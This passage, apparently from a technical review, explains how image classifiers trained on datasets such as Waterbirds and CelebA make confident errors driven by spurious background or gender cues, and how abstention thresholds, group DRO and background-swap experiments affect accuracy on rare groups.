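These photographs don't show how often a feeder triggers "hummingbird", because the researchers kept only those that all four of their test networks assigned to the class. Their larger collection, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, but two of the four networks still had to make the error on each photograph. A small check on ten photographs per cue, gathered without filtering by any network's answers, is a better guide. The adversarially trained network answered "hummingbird" for six of the ten feeders, "gondola" for eight of the ten canal or building scenes and "flagpole" for seven of the ten American flags.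 The average probabilities of those classes were 57%, 61% and 70%.

The researchers then removed the positive contributions of the spurious patterns from the logits. Errors fell from 21 of the 30 photographs to 7, and the average probability fell from about 63% to 10%. This is good evidence that the patterns caused most of the network's confidence on these pictures. The change lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points.

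To compare networks, the researchers calculated how often a photograph of the object gets a higher probability for its class than a photograph of only the cue does. A perfect network would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two kinds of photograph apart would score 0.5. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.630. A large ConvNeXt scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes. Some of the extra classes are the cues themselves, such as bird feeders, so the network has a separate label for them.

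A classifier can score high and still make confident errors, because the score compares probabilities without measuring how high they are. The pretrained ConvNeXt scored 0.93 for "quill", but it answered "quill" for more than 70% of the photographs that showed only handwriting. Its probabilities for that answer ranged from 15% to 97%.

The network comes closest to ignoring the object in the class "puck". It classified all of the cue-only photographs for this class, which show ice hockey players without a visible puck, as "puck". The researchers conclude that the puck was too small in the training photographs for the network to learn it at all. A picture of a puck on a table would test this, since a network that had learned only the players and the rink should fail to recognise it.

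### Scenes without birds

If a classifier has low confidence in unfamiliar pictures, its users can reject them by setting a confidence threshold. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined whether this works when the unfamiliar picture contains a familiar cue. They trained ResNet-18 networks on Waterbirds, varying the share of birds whose background matched their type (the training correlation), and tested them on land and water scenes with no birds.

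The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of familiar bird images, then measured the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepted, known as the false positive rate. The unfamiliar pictures came from three unrelated collections and showed house numbers or other scenes.

| Training correlation | Bird-free land and water scenes accepted | Unrelated pictures accepted (average) |
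|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The classifiers accepted the bird-free scenes most often at every level of correlation. The effect of the correlation is uncertain. Acceptance of these scenes rose by 14.5 points as the correlation increased from 0.5 to 0.9, with almost all of the rise before 0.7, but the standard deviation across the four training runs was 12 to 13 points. Acceptance of unrelated pictures rose more, by about 32 points, even though they contained neither birds nor the usual backgrounds.

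At a correlation of 0.5, water does not predict the type of bird, so a learned link between water and waterbirds can hardly explain why the networks accepted 60% of the scenes. A simpler explanation is that a lake without a bird looks much like a lake with one. The threshold could explain some of the rise at stronger correlations. If a stronger correlation lowers the network's confidence on mismatched birds, the threshold must drop so that 95% of familiar images are still accepted, and more unfamiliar images then pass even if their scores do not rise.

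Ming and colleagues used the energy score for the table, not softmax confidence. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit, which measures how large the logits are overall. A higher energy score can accompany lower softmax confidence. Logits of 5 and 5 give an energy score of 5.7 and a confidence of 50%, while logits of 5 and 0 give 5.0 and 99.3%. At a correlation of 0.7, however, the results were similar with softmax confidence, with 74.7% of the bird-free scenes and 47.5% of the unrelated pictures accepted.

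The predicted labels are clearer evidence that the background determined the answer. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

Ming and colleagues also proved that if a linear classifier gives a cue any weight, then for every confidence level below 100%, some picture without object evidence will produce that level. In the additive model, when the classes are equally common, the cue must supply b = ln[c / (1 − c)] to reach confidence c, or about 4.6 for 99% confidence. The proof assumes that cues can be arbitrarily strong, and it does not show how common confident answers without an object are.

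Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that softmax confidence was still a poor way to reject such pictures. They used a ResNet-50 and again set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Softmax confidence accepted 87.9% of the bird-free scenes and 74.1% of Spurious ImageNet. Another method measured how close an image's internal features were to those of the nearest training images, and it accepted only 4.8% of the bird-free scenes.

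The features therefore reflected the bird's absence, even though the softmax probabilities mostly did not. With only two classes, a scene can be far from every training image and still lie well on the waterbird side of the boundary. This is further evidence that a network can base a confident prediction on a cue even when its features carry information about the object.

How much this method helped depended on the dataset. On UrbanCars, where city and country cars usually appear with matching backgrounds and objects, it accepted 42.5% of the scenes without a car, compared with 97.3% for softmax confidence. But it accepted 70.4% of Spurious ImageNet, little better than softmax confidence. With a classifier trained to predict hair colour, the method accepted 94.4% of pictures of bald men. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a network on Waterbirds generally made it worse at detecting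 bird-free scenes, especially with feature-based methods. This may help explain why the two feature-based methods that Ming and colleagues tried on their trained networks still accepted 58% and 69% of the scenes.

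## Confident errors in the rare groups of Waterbirds and CelebA

Networks trained on Waterbirds often classify an empty lake as a waterbird. Most birds in the dataset match their backgrounds, so the background misleads the network mainly in the few images where they don't match. Researchers usually study such rare groups with Waterbirds and with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Jones and colleagues measured both confidence and accuracy on the two datasets.

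### How the datasets were made

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of the Caltech-UCSD Birds photographs, which come with exact outlines, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places collection. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes. All other species count as landbirds.

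In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. In the test set only half do, so there are enough mismatched birds to estimate accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set when they calculate average test accuracy, so the average can be high even when the classifier gets many mismatched birds wrong.

The CelebA task uses labels that came with the photographs. The network predicts whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious cue is gender, as annotators judged it from the picture. Blond men are rare in the test set too, because the researchers could not create more of them as they could with waterbirds in forests.

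Papers sometimes assign the Waterbirds group sizes to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues, for example, list them in an order that would make waterbirds on water the largest group. Landbirds on land are the largest, as shown in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024), which gives group percentages for both Waterbirds and CelebA. The CelebA counts below come from *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026).

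Some bird labels are also doubtful. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the eastern towhee, western meadowlark and western wood pewee as waterbirds, although all three live on land. With such a label, a network that correctly and confidently classifies a towhee in a forest as a landbird appears to make a confident error. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) therefore also tests its method on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

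### What the cue alone predicts

To be calibrated on the training set, a classifier that sees only the background of a bird picture, or only the gender of the person in a portrait, must give each label a probability equal to that label's share of the training images with the same cue. For a land background, the probability of "landbird" is 3,498 / (3,498 + 56), or 98.4%. The table gives the result for every group.

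| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Cue-only prediction | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | landbird, 98.4% | yes |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | waterbird, 85.2% | no |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | landbird, 98.4% | no |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | waterbird, 85.2% | yes |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | not blond, 75.8% | yes |
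| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | not blond, 98.0% | yes |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | not blond, 75.8% | no |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | not blond, 98.0% | no |

The classifier is wrong about all 56 waterbirds on land, each time with 98.4% confidence. That confidence is correct for the 3,554 land images as a whole, because 98.4% of them show landbirds. High confidence in a rare-group error can therefore accurately reflect the class frequencies in the training data.

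The prediction is more confident on land than on water only because landbirds are more common. Each background multiplies the odds of the matching bird by about 19, since 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds overall, so the odds that a bird on land is a landbird are about 62 to 1, while the odds that a bird on water is a waterbird are only 5.7 to 1.

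Gender has a less symmetrical effect. About 15% of the people in the CelebA training set are blond, and knowing that someone is a woman raises the probability that she is blond only to 24.2%. The cue-only classifier therefore never predicts "blond". It is wrong about all blond people, but much less confident in its errors about women than about men. Gender alone can't explain why a network would classify a dark-haired woman as blond.

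These confidence levels are correct only for the training mix. In the Waterbirds test set, the background is unrelated to the type of bird. If waterbirds are as common there as in training, "landbird" is right for 76.8% of the land images and "waterbird" for 23.2% of the water images. The classifier's confidence would still be 98.4% on land images and 85.2% on water images.

A classifier can make a confident error even when it takes the bird's appearance into account. Suppose a bird's appearance is ten times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds, whatever the background. Combined with the training odds, this gives a 98.3% probability of "waterbird" on water but an 86.2% probability of "landbird" on land. The bird's appearance must favour "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1 to outweigh a land background. In CelebA, a man's hair must favour "blond" by more than 48 to 1 to make that label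 the more likely one, but a woman's by only 3.1 to 1. These differences may explain why waterbirds on land and blond men are usually the groups with the lowest accuracy.

Networks trained on these datasets use the bird and the hair as well as the cue. A classifier that used only the cue would correctly label 95.0% of images in the Waterbirds training mix and 85.1% in the CelebA mix, but none of the waterbirds on land or blond men. The ResNet-50 networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way had average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, and accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1% on their worst groups. They had also fitted almost every training image, including the rare ones. The cue-only figures therefore measure how well the cue predicts the label in the training data, not how confident these networks are.

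After one pass through the training images, the networks behaved more like classifiers that use only the cue. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy was already 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.6% and 25.0%.

A network that makes many errors on mismatched birds may still recognise the birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds that was 73.8% accurate on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it was 93.7% accurate on whichever type of bird it classified less well. The same change raised the accuracy of another network, trained without any mismatched birds, from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had evidently learned what the birds looked like, but the backgrounds often had more influence on their predictions.

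### Signed margins in each group

Jones and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with the same settings as Sagawa and colleagues and recorded their confidence. For two classes, their score is

c = ½ ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the predicted class. A probability of 50% gives a score of 0, 85.2% gives 0.87 and 98.4% gives 2.07. With k classes, they add ½ ln(k − 1) so that the score can't be negative. Using this score instead of the probability keeps the images in the same order of confidence.

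The cue-only classifier would give every landbird on land a signed margin of +2.07. It would misclassify every waterbird on land, with a margin of −2.07, and every landbird on water, with a margin of −0.87.

The trained networks' signed margins varied widely within each group. The worst group had consistently lower margins than the dataset as a whole and a disproportionate number of confident errors.

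The effect of the cue is harder to determine because the groups contain different images. Blond men may differ from blond women in the length and styling of their hair, and annotators may distinguish blond from brown hair differently for men and women. Waterbirds allows a cleaner comparison because the researchers chose the backgrounds. Even there, a large negative margin could come from a strong background, an unclear bird or a wrong label. Separating these explanations requires showing the classifier the same bird on both backgrounds.

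Wrong labels can be especially common among the most confident predictions. In one of the study's text datasets, accuracy in two groups dropped unexpectedly when the researchers kept only very confident predictions. They inspected the 20 highest-confidence examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled.

### Accuracy as the confidence threshold rises

If confident predictions are more often right, a classifier can avoid errors by abstaining when its confidence is below a threshold. This is called selective classification, and the share of images it still classifies is its coverage. Jones and colleagues applied one threshold to all the images in a dataset, raised it gradually, and calculated each group's accuracy on the images that remained.

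With a 90% confidence threshold, the cue-only classifier for Waterbirds would answer only on the land images, which make up 74.1% of the training set. Its average accuracy would rise from 95.0% to 98.4%. But it would still misclassify every waterbird on land, and it would abstain on every waterbird on water, all of which it classified correctly without the threshold.

For the trained networks, average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five datasets in the study. The results for the worst group varied:

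| Dataset | Prediction | Spurious cue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | fell |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | rose, then fell |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lung | support device, such as a chest tube | rose, then fell |
| CivilComments (online comments) | toxic comment | mention of Christianity | mixed |
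| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | whether one sentence follows from the other | negation words | rose slowly |

On CelebA, the more confident the network was about an image in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong. Trusting only its most confident predictions would therefore have increased the error rate for that group. On Waterbirds, the rise was small, apart from fluctuations at low coverage, where the few remaining images made the estimates noisy.

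Doctors use chest tubes to drain fluid from around the lung, so a network trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. The network usually does worst on the smallest group, patients who have fluid but no support device. This group includes people whom doctors have not yet diagnosed or treated, for whom a correct prediction would be most useful.

The results also held when Jones and colleagues measured confidence with Monte Carlo dropout instead of softmax probabilities. This method runs the network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off, and confidence is higher when the probability varies less between runs. Worst-group accuracy still fell on CelebA, and it fell more noticeably on Waterbirds than it had with softmax confidence.

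### Whether abstention helps all groups equally

Abstention can raise a group's accuracy and still leave it further behind the others. On MultiNLI, lowering average coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but raised the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%.

To judge whether a threshold treats groups equally, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them at random, regardless of group. If it keeps a share r of all right answers and a share w of all wrong ones, a group whose original accuracy was A would have an accuracy of

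A × r / [A × r + (1 − A) × w]

For example, a threshold that keeps 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones should raise a group's accuracy from 60% to 85.7%. On all five datasets, the worst group did considerably worse than this comparison predicts. In the extreme case of the cue-only classifier, the 90% threshold removes 77% of its wrong answers overall, but none of its wrong answers on images of waterbirds on land.

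The researchers also proved that a large initial gap makes equal treatment difficult. Suppose the worst group has 60% accuracy and the other images have 97%, so their error rates are 40% and 3%. For abstention to help the worst group as much as the comparison requires, borderline predictions must be at least 13 times as common in that group as in the rest, matching the ratio of the error rates. A threshold just above zero removes only borderline predictions, so it helps a group very little if most of its errors are confident.

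Later researchers have taken up this concern. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends reporting results by group and checking whether confidence scores depend on spurious correlations. *The Margin Knows the Background* examines how unevenly vision-language models abstain across groups when all groups share one threshold.

### Why confidence can make accuracy worse

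Jones and colleagues proved a result that fits the fall in accuracy on CelebA. It applies to any group whose signed margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a further condition on its shape. As the abstention threshold rises, such a group's accuracy never falls if it was at least 50% without abstention, and never rises if it was below 50%.

To see why, let R(t) be the share of the group that the classifier gets right with a confidence of at least t, and W(t) the share that it gets wrong with at least that confidence. Accuracy at threshold t is then

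A(t) = R(t) / [R(t) + W(t)]

Suppose the signed margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Threshold | Right answers, share of group | Wrong answers, share of group | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 100% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes 78% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones. The distribution is centred on the negative side, so the right answers lie further out in the tail, where the distribution thins more quickly. With a mean of +0.5, the two percentages would be swapped, and accuracy would rise from 69.1% to 82.2% and then 91.5% as the threshold increased.

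The condition on the shape, called left-log-concavity, is that the logarithm of the share of images with a margin under a given value must form a curve that bends downwards below the mean. In effect, as the threshold moves further out in the tail, each small step must remove a larger fraction of what remains. Normal distributions meet this condition, as do symmetrical mixtures of two equally wide normal distributions, even those with two peaks. Distributions with very heavy tails may not, because extreme margins thin out too slowly. In that case, even a group with high accuracy can become less accurate at high thresholds.

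CelebA fits the theorem well, since its worst group had less than 50% accuracy while average accuracy was far above 50%. Waterbirds does not meet the conditions. Its worst group had more than 50% accuracy, but its signed margins were skewed towards confident errors (skewness −0.30). A low threshold can remove many narrow mistakes from such a group, while a high one leaves more of the long tail of confident mistakes. This plausibly explains the rise and fall, but Jones and colleagues leave open which distributions generally produce that pattern.

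The theorem doesn't depend on a misleading cue. A group of blurred photographs with 40% accuracy and symmetrical margins would also lose accuracy as the threshold rose. Falling accuracy therefore shows that confidence is misleading within a group, but not what causes it to be misleading.

Temperature scaling can't solve the problem either. With two classes, it multiplies every signed margin by the same positive number, so the images keep the same ranking by confidence. Scaling may bring the stated probabilities closer to the classifier's average accuracy, but at any given coverage the classifier still labels the same images and makes the same mistakes, including those in the rare group.

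### Training for equal accuracy across groups

Both results suggest that reducing differences in accuracy between groups before applying a threshold should make abstention safer. Jones and colleagues tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues. Standard training minimises the average loss over all the training images. The loss for an image is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Group DRO instead minimises the average loss of the group with the highest average loss. It does this by giving more weight to groups with high loss during training, so every training image needs a group label.

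This weighting alone did not help on CelebA, where a network trained with group DRO and ordinary settings had 41.1% accuracy on its worst group, the same as with standard training. Both networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, so neither had much loss left to reduce in any group. Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy when Sagawa and colleagues also prevented this close fit, either by stopping training early or by penalising large network weights much more heavily.

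They then compared three training methods, choosing the best settings for each:

| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Each group sampled equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Like training on random backgrounds, equal sampling works because it makes half of the birds on land waterbirds, so the background provides no evidence about the label. Average accuracy falls because it still weights the groups by their original shares, and with those shares the background helps predict the label.

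Jones and colleagues found that group DRO made the worst group's signed margins much more like the average. With this training, the group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate expected if abstention treated all groups equally. Small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Training that improves a rare group's accuracy can also make confidence more informative within that group.

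Equal accuracy may not have caused the whole improvement. On Waterbirds, the group DRO network also had a penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as in standard training. The penalty alone is unlikely to explain the better accuracy, since Sagawa and colleagues found that adding it to standard training lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. But it may have contributed to the change in the margins. The theorems also concern the whole distribution of margins, so two groups with equal accuracy could respond differently to a threshold.

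Group DRO can tolerate imperfect group labels. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the group labels with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four attributes chosen as distractions, such as smiling. The network had 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when the labels used gender and 37.8% with standard training.

O'Mahony and colleagues avoided group labels by using the network's uncertainty about its training images. They selected images with class scores near zero, removed those whose labels looked wrong, and sorted the rest into clusters. On CelebA, one cluster contained people with hair between brown and blond, another unusual images such as poorly lit ones, and a third blond people with masculine features. After a person inspected the clusters, the researchers retrained the last layer on a balanced selection.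 Worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA.

This success may be compatible with the confident errors that Jones and colleagues found, because O'Mahony and colleagues studied training images. They suggest that the network may have memorised the unusual ones while remaining relatively unsure of them. Low confidence could then help researchers find rare cases in the training set, even though the network makes confident errors on new images of the same kind.

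Another approach is to lower confidence on errors directly. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) find the images in a held-out set that a trained network misclassifies. They then train it further to give every class the same probability on those images and to predict the correct labels of the others. For rare groups, this depends on having enough of their errors in the held-out set. In the version of Waterbirds described in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, the validation set has roughly the same mix of groups as the training set, and only 13 of its 1,199 images show waterbirds on land.

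### A separate threshold for each group

A single threshold can also fail a rare group when the classifier may give more than one answer. In conformal prediction, the classifier returns a set of labels, and researchers use held-out images to choose a threshold so that the set includes the correct label at a target rate, such as 90%. With two classes, returning both labels amounts to abstaining.

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, tested such sets on Waterbirds and CelebA. In one Waterbirds test, they trained a classifier in the standard way on features from CLIP. With a target of 90%, its sets included the correct label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so a rate of 91% on the other images would have met the overall target.

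The researchers then gave each combination of bird and background its own threshold. The rate for the worst group rose to 85% because the average set in that group grew from 1.08 labels to 1.28. The classifier and its probabilities did not change, so it was as confident in its errors as before, but the new thresholds required more confidence to rule out the rare combination.

Octadion and colleagues conclude that the choice of thresholds matters far more than the training method. Their strongest evidence is that when each group had its own threshold, the training method changed the worst group's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points. The difference is small partly because separate thresholds are set to reach 90% in every group. With one shared threshold, the training method mattered a great deal. Retraining the last layer on equally represented groups, a method from Kirichenko and colleagues,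 also brought the rate to 85% in the CLIP test.

Separate thresholds require information about the cue as well as the image's class scores. When the researchers predicted the background or gender from the network's features, the worst group's rate stayed within two percentage points of its value with the true labels in 30 of 34 combinations of dataset, features and training method. The features therefore usually contained enough information to correct for the cue, even when the classifier's confidence did not.

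## Changing the cue while the object stays the same

To measure how much a misleading cue changes a classifier's confidence in a given image, researchers can use a paired swap. They show the classifier the same object twice, change only the cue, and compare the scores. Giving each group its own threshold compensates for the cue but doesn't measure this change.

Swapping the background behind the same object removes the differences between objects that complicate a comparison of groups. Suppose a bird's appearance adds a to the log-odds for "landbird", a forest behind it adds f, and a lake subtracts w. The log-odds are then a + f in the forest and a − w on the lake. For a single bird, the difference is f + w, because a cancels out however clear or blurred the bird is. Between two groups of birds, any difference in the average value of a remains. If f and w are both 1, but a averages 4 among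 the birds in forests and 3 among those on lakes, the groups differ by 3, and the backgrounds account for only 2 of that.

Replacing a forest background with a lake changes the type of background, but also its brightness, colours and clutter, and how well the bird stands out, any of which might change the score. Researchers therefore need a second swap to another background of the same type, such as from one forest to another. This same-type control measures how much the score changes when the scene changes but its type doesn't. Xiao and colleagues used similar reasoning when they compared accuracy on random backgrounds with accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class. Pasting an object back into its own photograph, as Li did, is a weaker control because it captures the effects of blending and resizing but not those of a new scene.

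### Land and water behind the same bird

In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta made both kinds of swap with three vision-language models: OpenAI's CLIP, a CLIP model trained on the public LAION collection, and Google's SigLIP. The models were frozen, meaning they were used as released, with no training on Waterbirds. Any background effect must therefore come from their original training on captioned pictures, in which gulls are presumably often near water, rather than from the lopsided Waterbirds training set.

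These models classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. They turn the image and each description into vectors and measure the cosine similarity between them. The logit is this similarity multiplied by a fixed scale, which is 100 in the two CLIP models, so a difference of 0.03 in similarity becomes a margin of 3. The main test used descriptions of 200 bird species and pooled their logits into one score for waterbirds and one for landbirds. Using the words "waterbird" and "landbird" instead lowered OpenAI CLIP's accuracy from 84.5% to 70.6%.

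Sahoo and colleagues swapped backgrounds by pasting each of the 5,794 test birds onto four backgrounds, keeping its position and size fixed, which made 23,176 pictures. They tracked the margin of the class that the model had originally predicted, which turns negative if a swap reverses the answer. They then divided the average absolute change in margin for land-water swaps by that for same-type swaps. The last column below is the inverse of that ratio.

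| Model | Accuracy on Waterbirds | Land-water change divided by same-type change | 95% interval | Same-type change as a share of land-water change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 84.5% | 1.67 | 1.63–1.72 | 60% |
| LAION CLIP | 86.7% | 1.56 | 1.52–1.60 | 64% |
| SigLIP | 93.8% | 1.39 | 1.35–1.43 | 72% |

If the type of background made no difference, the ratio would be about 1. All three intervals lie well above that, so the type of background does affect the margin. The researchers had set a stricter standard, which required the entire interval to be above 1.5. SigLIP did not meet it, and LAION CLIP only just did.

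The same figures also show that the margin is unstable. Swapping one forest for another, or one lake for another, gives no information about the kind of bird, yet it moved the margin 60–72% as much as a change between land and water. Without these same-type swaps as a control, an experimenter would have attributed all of the land-water change to the type of background.

The ratio is easy to misread because it compares the average sizes of changes regardless of direction, so random changes count even when they cancel out. If same-type changes follow a normal distribution and changing the type adds a constant shift, a ratio of 1.67 implies a shift of about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the same-type changes, and about 89% of land-water swaps would move the margin in the expected direction. For SigLIP's ratio of 1.39, the shift would be 0.9 standard deviations and the share about 82%.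 On these assumptions, the type of background has a fairly consistent effect, though the size of that effect in any one picture depends heavily on the scene.

Swapping the backgrounds also changed accuracy in the expected direction. Moving mismatched birds to their usual type of background raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons (three models, two sets of descriptions and two groups of birds), and moving matched birds to the other type lowered it in all 12. Sahoo and colleagues warn, however, that the variety of scenes and the flaws in the pasted images limit what the swaps can prove about causes.

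The averages also can't distinguish the additive model from one with an extra drop for conflict. In the additive model, replacing a forest with a lake shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every bird, whether the change creates a conflict or removes one. An extra drop would make some shifts larger than others, but averaging their sizes hides the difference.

### Smaller margins but still too many errors

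On the ordinary Waterbirds test images, mismatched birds tended to get smaller margins than matched ones. In a random pair of one matched and one mismatched bird, the matched bird has the larger margin 69–75% of the time, depending on the model. The figure was still 67–72% when the researchers counted only correct predictions, so the conflict lowers the model's confidence in many mismatched birds it gets right, not just in those it gets wrong.

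Abstention may be unsafe because a model can abstain much more often on some groups of images than on others. Sahoo and colleagues chose a threshold on validation images so that each model would answer about 80% of the time. OpenAI CLIP answered 80.3% of the test images overall but only 67.0% in the group it answered least, a coverage gap of 13.3 percentage points. The gap was 22.0 points for LAION CLIP and 15.6 for SigLIP.

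OpenAI CLIP was wrong on 9.8% of the images it answered overall, and on 28.1% of those in its worst group. The researchers compared this with the imaginary classifier of Jones and colleagues, which keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but ignores group when choosing them. That classifier would have been wrong on 22.7% of the worst group's answered images, about five percentage points less than with the real margins. The worst group's error rate was clearly higher than the imaginary classifier's in five of the six combinations of model and descriptions.

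A model's margin can be smaller on conflicting images in general and still not separate wrong answers from correct ones. For example, a model that abstains when the margin is below 2 might be given three images of birds with misleading cues. In the first, the object evidence is 2 and the cue evidence is 3, so the model favors the wrong class by 1 and abstains. In the second, the object evidence is 5 and the cue evidence is 1, so the model answers correctly with a margin of 4. In the third, these values are reversed, so the model answers incorrectly with the same margin, and the threshold doesn't catch the error.

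Stricter thresholds helped the worst group less than the rest. When Sahoo and colleagues lowered the target coverage from 90% to 70%, OpenAI CLIP's overall error rate fell by 45%, from 12.6% to 6.9%, while the worst group's fell by 22%, from 30.6% to 24.0%. With the simpler "waterbird" and "landbird" descriptions, the worst group's error rate rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. It also rose in the other two models, where it started above 50%. The theorem of Jones and colleagues predicts this pattern for groups in which a classifier is usually wrong, and these models showed it without any training on the dataset.

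### Margin and maximum logit

Another common confidence score is the maximum logit, which ignores the runner-up. Sahoo and colleagues relate it to the margin by splitting the top two logits, z(1) and z(2), into an average and a difference:

average = [z(1) + z(2)] / 2

margin = z(1) − z(2)

maximum logit = average + margin / 2

The average of the two logits measures how well the picture fits the descriptions overall, and the margin between them measures how much better it fits one than the other. Suppose a matched bird has logits of 30 and 25, and a mismatched one has 29.5 and 28. Their maximum logits are nearly equal, but their margins are 5 and 1.5, so a threshold on the margin is much more likely to reject the mismatched bird.

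Waterbirds has only two classes, so findings about the margin's ranking there also apply to softmax confidence. In the swap experiment, the type of background hardly affected the average of the two logits. Swapping between land and water backgrounds changed this average only 1.04 to 1.09 times as much as swapping between backgrounds of the same type. The background mainly shifted the balance between the classes, as the additive model assumes.

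Sahoo and colleagues then tested whether the maximum logit would make abstention fairer. They used Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of ordinary photographs with 60 categories in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light. The table gives results at a target coverage of 80%, with the margin first and the maximum logit second.

| Dataset and model | Coverage gap, points | Overall error | Worst-group error |
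|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | 9.8% → 12.2% | 28.1% → 26.1% |
| Waterbirds, LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | 7.3% → 9.2% | 25.7% → 25.4% |
| Waterbirds, SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | 1.5% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 7.1% |
| NICO++, OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 | 6.6% → 10.9% | 11.3% → 16.7% |
| NICO++, LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 | 5.2% → 9.3% | 8.8% → 15.4% |
| NICO++, SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 | 1.9% → 5.8% | 2.6% → 9.1% |

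On Waterbirds, the maximum logit spread the model's answers much more evenly across the groups. It did not reliably improve the answers in the worst group, where the changes were within the range of chance, and it raised the overall error rate. Some of that increase is unavoidable. Mixing random noise into the margin would also even out coverage, because noise is unrelated to the groups, but it would lead to more errors. At the same coverage gap, the maximum logit's error rate on Waterbirds was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than that of the noisy margin.

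On NICO++, the maximum logit raised the worst context's error rate by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for OpenAI CLIP it was no better than adding noise. The way the groups are defined probably explains much of the difference from Waterbirds. The Waterbirds groups indicate whether bird and background agree, and this agreement affects the margin. A NICO++ context such as water may suit one category and not another, so the six contexts don't divide the photographs into agreeing and conflicting ones. On NICO++, the average of the two logits carried slightly more information about the context than the margin, although this was clear only for LAION CLIP. With 60 categories to confuse, the runner-up's score also helps detect errors, and the maximum logit leaves it out.

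Using a larger model did not consistently reduce the coverage gap. The larger OpenAI CLIP model reached 95.0% accuracy on Waterbirds, but its coverage gap was 31.8 points, up from 13.3 for the smaller model. The larger LAION model reached 93.4% accuracy, and its gap was 9.1 points, down from 22.0.

The researchers also designed a score to detect reliance on the background. They added 16 phrases such as "in a forest" and "on a lake" to the descriptions and gave an image a lower score if its margin varied a lot across phrases. The score narrowed the coverage gap for LAION CLIP but widened it for the other two models, and it raised the worst group's error rate in all three. Measuring sensitivity to the wording of a scene is evidently a poor substitute for changing the scene in the image.

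### Following the background through the network

Wang and Lu used paired swaps to study where a background takes effect inside a network. Here, too, a cue's effect is how much removing it lowers z(c), the logit of the class the network predicted for the original image. They kept only pairs in which z(c) fell by at least 0.5.

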